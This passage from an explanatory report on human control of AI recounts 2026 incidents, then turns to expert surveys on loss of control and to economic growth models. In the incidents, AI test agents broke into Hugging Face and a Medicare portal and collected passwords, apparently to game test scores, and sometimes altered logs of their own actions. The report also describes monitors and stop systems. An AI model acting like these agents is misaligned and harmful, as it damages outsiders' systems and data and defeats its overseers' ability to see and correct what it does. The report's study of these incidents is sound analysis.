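So the two kinds of cause overlap. The agents pursued their goal past the limits people had set, but developers had rewarded them for similar behaviour and then given them tasks they could not complete honestly. The agents collected passwords and took control of computers because this was useful for the task, which fits the power-seeking argument, but their goal was a passing score on a test. In its cases, Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

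The safeguards that customers get would have helped. In OpenAI's experiments after the attack, its usual instructions and software made models more than a hundred times less likely to break into systems during ExploitGym tasks. These results are preliminary and come from the company itself. They are also only partly reassuring, because the agent that entered the Medicare portal was also an internal one running without the usual safeguards. Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, often with fewer restrictions.

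### Weeks and months before anyone knew

The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, nine days after the agents first entered Hugging Face's systems and 55 days after OpenAI staff first saw agents on the message board.

Hugging Face noticed the attack itself. It cut off access on 13 July, according to Dubach, who summarises the company's report on his personal website. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had informed the police, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer asking whether its own data were safe. The companies connected the attack to OpenAI only after OpenAI investigated a separate alert on 19 July and found Hugging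 Face passwords among files its agents had stored.

Australia waited much longer. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* reports that OpenAI had asked an agent to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into the Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

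This happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, 54 days later, but took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The warning arrived on 10 September, 83 days after the access. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the access to 18 June, which makes the delay 84 days. That count mixes time zones, because 18 June was the US date and 10 September the Australian one.

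OpenAI emailed its warning to an address where the public can report security problems. Staff first looked at it after almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about it after nine days. The government's procedures therefore added to the delay, although OpenAI could easily have telephoned a minister.

At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He admitted its response "was not good enough". He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

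Anthropic's earliest case dates from April, so the company took between 85 and 114 days to find it. It started looking only after OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face attack. It then found all three cases within two days and notified the organisations three days later. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything. AISI was the fastest to detect an incident, taking three days at most, and was alerted when an agent used a network known for hiding the origin of internet traffic. A less conspicuous agent might have continued for longer.

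These delays matter because people cannot refuse or reverse an action they don't know about. Apart from Hugging Face, the organisations whose systems the agents entered mostly depended on the developer to tell them. OpenAI has now informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. It acknowledged another case, which it called the "wiki incident", only after Reuters reported it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. The known cases may well be a small share of the total.

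### Disputes about motive, independence and loss of control

OpenAI and METR describe the agents' motive differently. In OpenAI's account, the agents looked online for the solutions to their tasks. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to understand the scoring program, since they could already calculate the answers. The motive affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would stop an agent that wants to copy them but would do little about agents that try to deceive the people or programs checking their work. METR's investigators found that agents had altered the record of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that the attempts it saw did not affect the logs its monitors ultimately use, and that there was little evidence of attempts to mislead human reviewers.

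METR's investigation was only partly independent. Its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 full transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication, but METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was removed apart from what it discloses in the report. METR received free use of OpenAI's models but no other payment. It also admits that it made some drafting and editing decisions partly to encourage other companies to invite investigators.

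The investigation did not cover the early incidents during training or how OpenAI responded to the attack. The account of OpenAI's missed warnings therefore comes largely from OpenAI itself, though it reflects poorly on the company. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and test whether a company's planned fixes would work.

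A smaller disagreement concerns the US Department of Education. OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had found access keys for government data while gathering information there, but had collected only public information. The AI evaluation organisation Transluce says that agents apparently from OpenAI also tried and failed to hack into the department's website, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). OpenAI has not confirmed this, and the department found no sign that its systems were affected.

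Whether any of this counts as "loss of control" depends on the definition. California's lawsuit against OpenAI uses the phrase, and alleges 80 incidents and a company culture that puts growth before safety. The Hugging Face attack would not meet the strict definition in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, because OpenAI could have stopped the agents whenever it chose to. But by a looser definition based on control in practice, OpenAI had lost control for as long as it did not know what the agents were doing.

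### Training pauses and delayed models

OpenAI stopped all its ExploitGym tests soon after finding the connection to Hugging Face, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model involved. It also froze training for two weeks, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI addestra l'AI senza Internet dopo le evasioni degli agenti*. On 25 September it announced another pause, for its latest models, hours after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites.

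The immediate reason seems instead to have been an incident described in The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, in which a model in training used a configuration error to contact an outside chatbot. Training resumed on 1 October, six days after the announcement, with the models cut off from the internet. They now practise on an imitation of the web with its own search engine and copies of pages. Anthropic had also switched to offline training. Browsing the real web helps agents improve, so both companies gave up a benefit for safety.

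OpenAI also built a central system called Control Room that can stop any research job within 35 seconds. A second model monitors each advanced model in training and can order a stop, and if Control Room fails, the models stop working until it recovers. OpenAI wants staff to be notified within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something suspicious, and expects them to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. If everything went to plan, a model would stop about an hour after the monitor flagged it, well within the 13 hours that the agents took to spread through Hugging Face's systems.

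OpenAI says its present monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But its staff did receive alerts in June and July, and they let one test continue and restarted others, so earlier alerts will help only if staff act on them. According to IT Brief New Zealand, when OpenAI replayed past failures of another model designed for long tasks, the new controls caught far more of the misbehaviour, and what they missed was minor. An agent that finds a new way round the controls would be a harder test than a replay of known failures.

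The companies also delayed products. OpenAI postponed its Astra model in August while it improved security, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. It later shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it needed more time to meet its safety criteria. It released GPT-6.2 Astra instead soon afterwards, on 17 November, according to *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) in the Brazilian business magazine Exame.

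Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It later delayed a stage of training to strengthen security, and suspended some tests that gave models access to the internet. The company was no longer committed to pausing development, because it had removed that pledge from its safety policy in February 2026. It could still stop when it thought this was right, as it did here, but outsiders could no longer hold it to a promise made before stopping required any sacrifice.

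These pauses count against the strongest version of the competition argument, that competition prevents any company from slowing down. Both companies slowed down temporarily, and both their leaders called for the whole industry to do so. But the pauses OpenAI announced lasted only days or weeks. In November, staff at both companies told Axios that some unreleased models were more capable and harder to control, and that the companies were discussing whether to keep such models internal or stop training even more advanced ones. According to Exame's summary of the interviews, neither company had announced a general halt. President Trump had already rejected one in September, saying that the US was not going to be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. For now, each company decides for itself when a risk is serious enough to stop.

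### Outside evaluators and voluntary promises

In November OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to evaluate its work from inside the company. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest training run based on rewards. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each study needs. Anthropic has made a similar promise.

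This should fix one of the weaknesses in METR's earlier investigation, because evaluators already inside the company can follow a problem as it develops. In May, an evaluator with access to the agents' transcripts might have recognised the message board as more than a software fault. But an evaluator who finds a problem may not be able to stop the work, and under a voluntary agreement the company decides what to do about it. Evaluators who depend on a company's invitation also have a reason to stay on good terms with it, as METR acknowledged. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish its findings.

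OpenAI links the evaluations to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, although a company that breaks its commitments risks its reputation. The accord may still have had some effect, because two months later OpenAI had named its evaluators and said what they would do. However, its influence is hard to separate from that of the lawsuit, the parliamentary inquiries and the embarrassment of the incidents.

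A legal duty to report incidents would fill a gap left by voluntary promises. The Australian government is considering such a duty for security incidents involving AI, and hopes to introduce a law on AI safety in 2027. OpenAI has told parliament that it would welcome the duty. If companies had been required to inform affected organisations within three days of documenting an incident, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August instead of 10 September. The duty would not have shortened the 54 days before that, because doing so would require companies to watch their agents more closely. It would also have been of little use if the warning had again gone to an inbox that staff checked once a day.

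### Who restored control

Developers and testers ended most of these incidents by stopping the runs, closing accounts and shutting down models. Outsiders also helped. Hugging Face expelled the agents before OpenAI knew they were there, and a programmer kept AISI's most serious case from getting worse by refusing suspicious code. AISI admits that several cases were only narrowly contained, that this depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier was in place that would reliably stop a more capable agent. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, writes in Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot and might be the last.

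Stopping the agents did not undo everything they had done. The package had already run on 15 computers, which Anthropic could not reverse, and Hugging Face could change its passwords but could not undo the copying of its private data. People still passed the test of reversal, because they could stop the agents and decide differently next time. They did worse on understanding, since they took weeks to work out what had happened even with the agents' written reasoning.

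The agents overrode limits on their own access, but none took over a collective decision. The Medicare agent read files about health spending but did not change a budget or anyone's benefits, and no agent cast a vote, set an agenda or acquired formal authority over people. The collective issue was that Hugging Face, Services Australia and the programmer bore risks from tests they had not agreed to and did not know about.

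The developers could also switch these models off with little disruption. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that only a few OpenAI employees used, so shutting it down interrupted no public service. It would be much harder to shut down a model that a city depended on to pay its staff and run its ambulances.

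## What experts and the public expect

No city has yet had to shut down an AI model it depended on, so the chance that people would manage it is a matter of opinion. Several surveys have collected such opinions, but their questions and answers differ a lot.

### The Pew canvassing of 2022

In an early attempt to gauge expectations, the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and Elon University asked whether AI systems would by 2035 "be designed to allow humans to easily be in control" of most technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. *The Future of Human Agency* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023) reports that 56 per cent of those who answered said no and 44 per cent said yes.

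The Pew Research Center emailed more than 10,000 experts and interested members of the public between 29 June and 8 August 2022. Only 540 people answered, about one for every twenty invitations, and some of them got the link from another invitee. Among those who described their work, 37 per cent were professors or teachers and 7 per cent were technology developers or administrators. Pew says the results apply only to the people who took part.

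The question was also awkwardly worded. Because it said "easily", someone who expected people to stay in control, but with difficulty, had to answer no. Pew describes the people who said yes as those who "hope or expect" this outcome, so the 44 per cent may include people who hoped for it but did not expect it.

Many who said no thought that the companies and governments running these systems had little to gain from giving users control. Others said that people value convenience and rarely use the control they already have, or that the systems are too complex for most people to direct. Those who said yes often expected laws, social norms and better digital skills to catch up with the technology, as they had before. They also thought companies would protect users' control to keep their customers. Robert Atkinson, the head of a technology policy institute, told the Pew Research Center that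 people would be able to override most systems, and that nobody would buy one that didn't improve people's lives. That may be true of customers, but the people who received Robodebt letters could not switch to another welfare agency.

The question concerned people's own lives, but one participant, Sam Lehman-Wilzig, a professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, also addressed collective decisions. He expected competing companies to offer personal AI systems that follow each user's values. But he thought AI would make public policy by itself, and that people would be happy with this once AI was less biased than human policymakers.

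In an essay for the Pew Research Center, Jamais Cascio of the Institute for the Future said he expected that in 2035 people would most commonly be wrong in believing they are in control. They would choose freely from the options a system offers, but the system would have left some out because they seemed obviously wrong or were hard to code. The system would then control the agenda without anyone intending it. Cascio added that the harm could be minor if people can choose an option the system didn't offer.

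The canvassing ended almost four months before ChatGPT's release, so it is now mainly a record of what experts thought before most people had used a chatbot.

### Two camps of AI experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI, most of them academics. He emailed 1,090 and estimates a response rate of 10 per cent. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows the five statements that he used to distinguish two views of AI, with the average rating in each profession:

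| Statement (shortened) | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
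| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

To see which answers went together, Field linked two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25 and unlikely to be due to chance. Experts who expected AI to remain a tool also tended to think that people could always switch it off and that the risks were overstated. Field calls this view "AI as a controllable tool". Those who expected AI to develop drives of its own tended to take catastrophic risks more seriously. He calls this view "AI as an uncontrollable agent".

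These camps are groups of opinions. Field did not assign each expert to one, so his results don't show how large the camps are. Many experts seem to belong to neither. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20 per cent must have agreed both that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them, because the two shares, 77 and 43 per cent, add up to 120. A correlation of 0.25 is also weak, since one answer accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the other.

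The professions gave similar answers about whether AI will develop drives of its own, but differed much more on whether people could always switch it off. However, the averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered.

#### Does unfamiliarity explain the disagreement?

Field thinks some of the scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. Only 21 per cent of his experts were at least fairly familiar with the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that power is useful for almost any goal). Among experts who knew the term "scalable oversight" well (it refers to ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than people), 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

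That 15 per cent is about 4 people out of 26, so a few different answers would change the result considerably. Worry about AI could also lead people to read about its risks, rather than the reverse. And the most concerned experts knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could argue that unfamiliarity with existing systems makes people worry.

A small experiment within the survey is also evidence that participants' opinions do not simply reflect a lack of knowledge. Field randomly gave each participant one of four short texts. Three warned about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention catastrophic risk. Opinions hardly changed after any of them. But people learn little about a field from less than five minutes of reading, and only 87 participants reached the last part of the survey.

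The statement about turning AI off also covers only part of human control. During the attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI could have switched its agents off but did not know it needed to. So an expert can correctly judge whether people are able to turn AI off and still overestimate how much control they have.

The two camps also don't cover the possibility that a few people keep full control of AI. One of Field's respondents wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports later interviews with 25 researchers, in which power concentration was also among the most common concerns. Twenty of them considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than researchers at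 the leading companies that this automation would cause explosive progress.

### The control question in the AI Impacts surveys

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes its October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The team gave random subsets of them different versions of many questions to find out how much the wording mattered.

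One version of a survey question asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered it, and the median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent. Another version specified the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the median answer was 10 per cent.

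These answers are inconsistent. Any catastrophe that happens because people can't control AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI advances, so the control question should produce an equal or lower probability. Naming a cause may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine. The doubling overstates the change in opinion, because people like round numbers and a modest change can move the median from 5 to 10 per cent. But the share of researchers who gave a probability of at least 10 per cent also varied with the wording, from 38 to 51 per cent.

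Wording has an even larger effect on when researchers expect AI to outperform people. The table also includes the most recent survey, from December 2024:

| Survey | One wording | Answer | Another wording | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Chance of catastrophe from AI advances | 5% | Chance of catastrophe from inability to control AI | 10% |
| 2023 | How many years until there is a 50% chance that machines do every task better and more cheaply? | 17 years | How likely is this in 10, 20 or 50 years? | 50% after 34 years |
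| 2024 | When is there a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply? | 2042 | When is there a 50% chance that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply? | 2098 |

The control question asks for the probability that people lose control and suffer a catastrophe as a result, so the answers do not show how likely researchers think a loss of control is on its own. A researcher who sees a 50 per cent chance that people lose control, and a 20 per cent chance that this would be catastrophic, should answer 10 per cent. So should one who puts the chances at 12.5 and 80 per cent, although the first considers a loss of control four times as likely. The question also leaves unclear whether permanent rule by a benevolent AI would count as severe disempowerment.

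#### The survey published in September 2026

AI Impacts published the results of the December 2024 survey in September 2026. The Hungarian financial news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the median answer to the general question rose from 5 to 10 per cent. The mean was 18.3 per cent. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 per cent of the researchers gave a probability of at least 10 per cent. Portfolio gives no separate figure for the control question.

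AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses (10 per cent). It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. Based on the responses alone, the share of all invitees who would give an answer of at least 10 per cent could be anywhere from about 5 to 95 per cent. The extremes are implausible because they would require all non-respondents to fall on the same side of that threshold. Grace and colleagues also found that most groups of researchers had responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates. But worried members of each group may still have been more willing to answer than their colleagues.

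Answers can depend heavily on who gives them. A Harvard audience answered a slightly modified version of the general question before a public event on existential risk from AI. Their mean was 50.5 per cent, about three times that of the AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend such an event, and they answered more than two years after the researchers did.

Compared with university researchers, the people closest to the most advanced systems are probably underrepresented in the AI Impacts surveys, because the leading AI companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its respondents.

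In the 2024 survey, more researchers were seriously worried about AI steering people, or helping some people to rule others, than about AI taking power for itself. Looking at the next thirty years, 77 per cent had substantial or extreme concern about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and around 70 per cent had the same level of concern about authoritarian governments using AI to control their people. The figure for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals was 46 per cent.

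In a separate study, which Portfolio also mentions, more than 4,000 AI researchers answered an open question about their main concern, and only 3 per cent named existential risk. Both results can be true, since someone can see a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and still think first of a problem that already exists.

Researchers did not agree on what to do either. In December 2024, 34 per cent of those surveyed preferred faster AI development over the next five years, 34 per cent preferred slower development and 29 per cent wanted the current speed. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The incidents of that summer may have changed some minds, but the two surveys had different questions and participants,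 so comparing them can't establish that.

### What the public expects and wants

Most Americans think people may well lose control of AI. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, describes a representative YouGov survey of 1,770 US adults, conducted for Yahoo News in October 2025. Sixty-three per cent said it was at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, and 53 per cent said the same about AI destroying humanity. At least a tenth of the public therefore seems to expect humanity to lose control of AI but survive, an outcome that the AI Impacts questions don't separate from the others.

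YouGov asked people to choose a phrase such as "somewhat likely", which could mean 30 per cent to one person and 70 per cent to another, so these majorities do not show that the public is six times as pessimistic as the researchers.

More than half of the 1,005 US adults polled by Elon University expected AI to do more harm than good to core human capacities over the next ten years, according to The Center Square's *Impact by AI on 12 core human capacities worsens by 2035*. These capacities included people's sense of individual agency.

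Pew has asked more directly whether people mind losing control. In its survey of US adults and AI experts, published in April 2025, 55 per cent of the public and 57 per cent of the experts wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. The experts were much more optimistic about AI than the public, so the wish for control is not just a sign of pessimism. Portfolio reports that 56 per cent of the experts but only 17 per cent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years.

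But the question was again about people's own lives. Someone who wants to turn off AI summaries on her phone may have no opinion on whether the city council should use AI to draft its budget. People may also want control but not use it, as some of Pew's experts warned in 2022. A better poll on collective decisions would name the decision, describe the AI's role and ask who should be able to overrule the AI.

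### How much weight an expected probability can bear

Surveys can show how widely opinions differ and what reasons people give, but not how often people lose control of advanced AI, because that has never happened on the scale these questions describe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that estimates of existential risk from AI rest on no historical data and follow no standard method. Field cites one AI researcher who puts the probability of catastrophe at 99 per cent and another who puts it below 1 per cent.

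The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, experienced forecasters and the public for specific predictions about AI and measures their accuracy over time, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Weather forecasts can be checked in a similar way, by seeing whether it rains on about three in ten of the days given a 30 per cent chance of rain. People who have predicted AI progress well for several years deserve more attention than others. But whether people keep control also depends on companies, courts and governments, and Grace and colleagues themselves warn that AI researchers may lack expertise in such non-technical matters.

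Some analyses need a probability for each step leading to an outcome, so even a reliable overall probability would not be enough. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare economic scenarios that depend on several separate steps, such as whether AI takes over the most important decisions and whether its goals are compatible with human welfare. They found no expert estimates for the individual steps and say the probabilities can only be guessed. A question the Forecasting Research Institute asked in spring 2026 does not provide these estimates, because it covered only a final outcome, an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population.

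Surveyors could instead ask how likely it is that, by a given year, people will be unable to reverse AI's most important decisions, and then how likely a catastrophe would be if that happened. The answers would still be opinions, but they would distinguish researchers who expect people to lose control and probably be fine from those who expect people to keep control but fear what would happen if they lost it.

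## Economic scenarios that take control for granted

Nobody knows how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI, but anyone who projects its economic effects has to handle the possibility somehow. A growth model can leave it out, so that people stay in charge because no equation allows anything else. A written scenario can include it as one branch. Economists can also give it a probability, as Growiec and Prettner do. Leaving out loss of control keeps the mathematics simple, but it can also determine the model's result.

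### Tool World and Agent World

The RAND report *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares two extreme futures for an advanced economy between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI agents work without supervision, do any job at least as well as a person and can copy themselves. These agents could be either delegated agents or autonomous actors in Korinek's terms, because the growth model does not specify who sets their objectives.

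In slightly simplified notation, the two economies produce

Tool World: *Y* = *K*^α (*AL*)^(1−α)

Agent World: *Y* = *K*^α [*A*(*L* + ω*N*)]^(1−α)

*Y* is output, *K* is capital such as buildings and machines, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of human workers and *N* is the number of AI agents. Each agent does the work of ω people, where ω is between 1 and 10. The exponent α, which Sytsma sets at 0.35, is capital's share of output.

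In the model, firms create agents by buying computing hardware. The economy spends a fixed share of GDP on hardware every year, between 0.3 and 10 per cent, and hardware gets 15 per cent cheaper each year. After a takeoff year between 2026 and 2030, the number of agents that a given amount of hardware can run also keeps growing. This growth is a simple way to represent agents helping to create more agents.

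Technology improves faster with more researchers, but new ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10 to 90 per cent more productive. In Agent World, AI agents become researchers, each doing the work of 1 to 20 people.

Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations, each with a different random combination of these values. Both worlds start with the same population, capital and technology.

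| | Average growth per year | Median growth per year | Average GDP in 2045, relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points faster per year on average. The median gap is 2.6 points, lower than the average because some runs have explosive growth.

Tool World grew faster in about 2 per cent of the runs, by an average of 0.1 points. In these runs hardware was scarce and the agents were hardly better than people. In the equations for research, AI assists human researchers in Tool World but not in Agent World. A real economy with disappointing agents could keep using its tools, so Tool World's faster growth in these runs may be an artefact of the equations.

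### How much larger Agent World would be

Sytsma's report variously puts Agent World's GDP in 2045 at roughly three times, 3.6 times and nearly four times Tool World's. Its online summary contains both higher figures. The detailed results put the average ratio at 3.55, so 3.6 is right. "Nearly four" may come from the comparison with an economy without AI, where the ratio is 3.68. "Three times larger" could be a loose rounding of 2.55, since an economy 3.55 times as large is 2.55 times larger.

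But a constant gap of 3.8 points would not produce a ratio of 3.6. If Agent World grew by 5.8 per cent every year and Tool World by 2.0 per cent, the ratio after twenty years would be

(1.058 / 1.020)²⁰ ≈ 2.1

The difference arises because growth compounds, so fast runs raise the average ratio by more than slow runs lower it. If there were only two runs, one with no gap and one with a gap of 7.6 points, the average gap would still be 3.8 points, but the ratios would be 1 and 4.2, which average 2.6. Sytsma reports that Agent World ended up several orders of magnitude larger in some runs. If it were 1,000 times as large in one run out of 1,000, that run alone would add 1 to the average ratio.

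The median growth rates give a better idea of a typical run:

(1.046 / 1.020)²⁰ ≈ 1.7

An economy 70 per cent larger would still be a huge gain. But it would be less than half the size of one "nearly four times" as large, and the difference depends on a minority of runs with extreme growth.

### Why the gap is an upper bound

Sytsma calls it unsurprising that Agent World usually wins, because he defines Tool World as an economy limited by human population growth, which slows from 0.7 to 0.5 per cent a year by 2045. Agent World avoids this limit by adding agents.

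Two further assumptions keep Tool World slow. AI tools help only researchers, so an accountant or a nurse benefits only when research leads to better technology. And in each run, the tools give researchers the same boost every year from 2025 to 2045. In Agent World, hardware gets cheaper every year and the number of agents grows. The gap between the two scenarios therefore reflects whether AI keeps improving, as well as whether it works autonomously or assists people.

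In Agent World, Sytsma assumes that the agents are safe and work reliably for human ends, that they can replace any worker, and that displaced workers find something else to do without unrest or a political backlash. He presents the result as an upper bound on the economic benefits, not a forecast. The bound holds only for the range of values he chose, and growth could be faster if AI made research itself much easier.

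The model implicitly assumes human control in two ways. First, it fixes the share of GDP that the economy spends on hardware. This share and the number of agents a unit of hardware can run are the best predictors of the gap between the two worlds. In reality, boards, parliaments and investors decide how much to spend, but each run of the model keeps its starting share for twenty years, even in runs where billions of agents do most of the work. Second, the model assumes that people benefit from whatever the agents produce. Sytsma acknowledges that this could fail if the agents' interests diverged from people's, or if the returns went mainly to the AI systems themselves.

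### What Tool World would have to offer instead

Sytsma then asks how valuable the benefits missing from the model, such as safety or stability, would have to be to justify staying in Tool World. He imagines a planner who compares twenty years of output in both worlds and discounts future output by 8 per cent a year. The planner would be indifferent between the two worlds if Tool World's output were 10 to 23 per cent higher. Tool World's discounted output over the twenty years is about twelve times the GDP of 2025, so the missing benefits would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times that year's GDP. The lowest figure is for a planner who strongly dislikes risk and so puts less value on Agent World's very large but uncertain gains.

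This is a one-off sum, not an annual cost. It seems low for an economy that would be 3.6 times as large on average, mainly because most of the gain comes late. At a discount rate of 8 per cent, a dollar of output in 2045 counts for only 21 cents. When Sytsma includes the years after 2045, the threshold rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 years of GDP.

Sytsma considers the threshold through 2045 relatively modest, and a simple calculation supports him. If losing control of AI would be as bad as losing a hundred years of GDP, avoiding a 3 per cent chance of it would be worth three years of GDP, which is more than any value in the range. But the model leaves out the risk of losing control, so it can't show whether Tool World would reduce that risk by that much.

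He also estimates the value of bringing the takeoff forward by a year, with a median of 60 per cent of a year's GDP. This figure overstates the cost of delaying the takeoff for safety tests, because the calculation moves the entire path of the economy forward by a year, including growth that would have happened anyway. The same method would give a value of about 20 per cent of GDP for an economy that grew by 2 per cent a year without any AI.

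### Firms, forecasters and a benevolent planner

Other economic projections rest on different assumptions about who decides, though these are seldom explicit. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) leave the decisions to firms in competitive markets. Firms assign each piece of work, such as reviewing a contract, to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Management is among the occupations that AI can affect, so firms assign managers' decisions in the same way. No firm in these scenarios keeps a person in charge of a decision just to be able to reverse it later.

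The paper describes three scenarios for 2030, in which GDP is 1.6 per cent (modest change), 8.3 per cent (substantial change) or 32 per cent (extreme change) higher than it would be without AI. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and the economy grows by 15 per cent a year. The median answers of the 10,980 US adults in an accompanying survey were close to the middle scenario. The survey covered AI's abilities, how widely people would use it, productivity, automation and the search for new jobs, but not who would be in control.

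Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out catastrophic risks and political economy, and they attach no probabilities to the scenarios. The omission of politics matters most in the extreme case, where workers' share of national income falls from 60 to 45 per cent in a few years. In the gradual disempowerment argument, people then lose influence over firms and states as well, but this political step cannot happen in the model.

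*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) left each forecaster to decide privately whether AI would stay under human control. The final sample included 69 economists and 52 experts from AI companies and AI policy. Only about 3 per cent of the experts invited completed the survey. The median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5 per cent a year in the late 2040s. If AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median forecast for that period was 3.5 per cent among economists and 5.3 per cent among AI experts.

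This rapid scenario describes what AI can do, not how widely organisations use it. The instructions reminded participants that regulation, social norms and practical difficulties could delay its use. An economist might therefore forecast the same 3.5 per cent whether she expects people to keep AI out of important decisions or to hand over those decisions with mixed results.

The forecasts also contain little information about catastrophes. Participants gave a middle estimate of growth, a low estimate that they thought growth had a 10 per cent chance of falling below, and a high estimate that they thought it had a 90 per cent chance of falling below. Someone who saw a 5 per cent chance that AI would wreck the economy could give almost the same three numbers as someone who saw no chance of it. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about the effects of highly capable AI than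 about how soon it would arrive. Different expectations about who would be in control may be one reason, but it is impossible to tell from the numbers alone.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an interactive simulator in which one benevolent planner makes every decision about saving and investment, aiming to make a typical consumer as well off as possible over time. Economists often use such a planner as a shortcut, since competitive markets would reach the same outcome under ideal conditions. Epoch AI chose it to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how the markets for AI will work. The simulated growth rate depends on the assumptions users enter.

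But a planner is also an assumption about power, and social choice theory would call this one a dictator. Unlike the altruist in Korinek and Balwit's warning, it also knows exactly what the typical consumer wants. GATE allows for energy shortages, and even for the heat that vast amounts of computing would release. Users can also make the planner uncertain about AI's progress, or let it undervalue research and so invest too little in AI, but the planner keeps the power to change course under both options.

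### Stories in which people lose control

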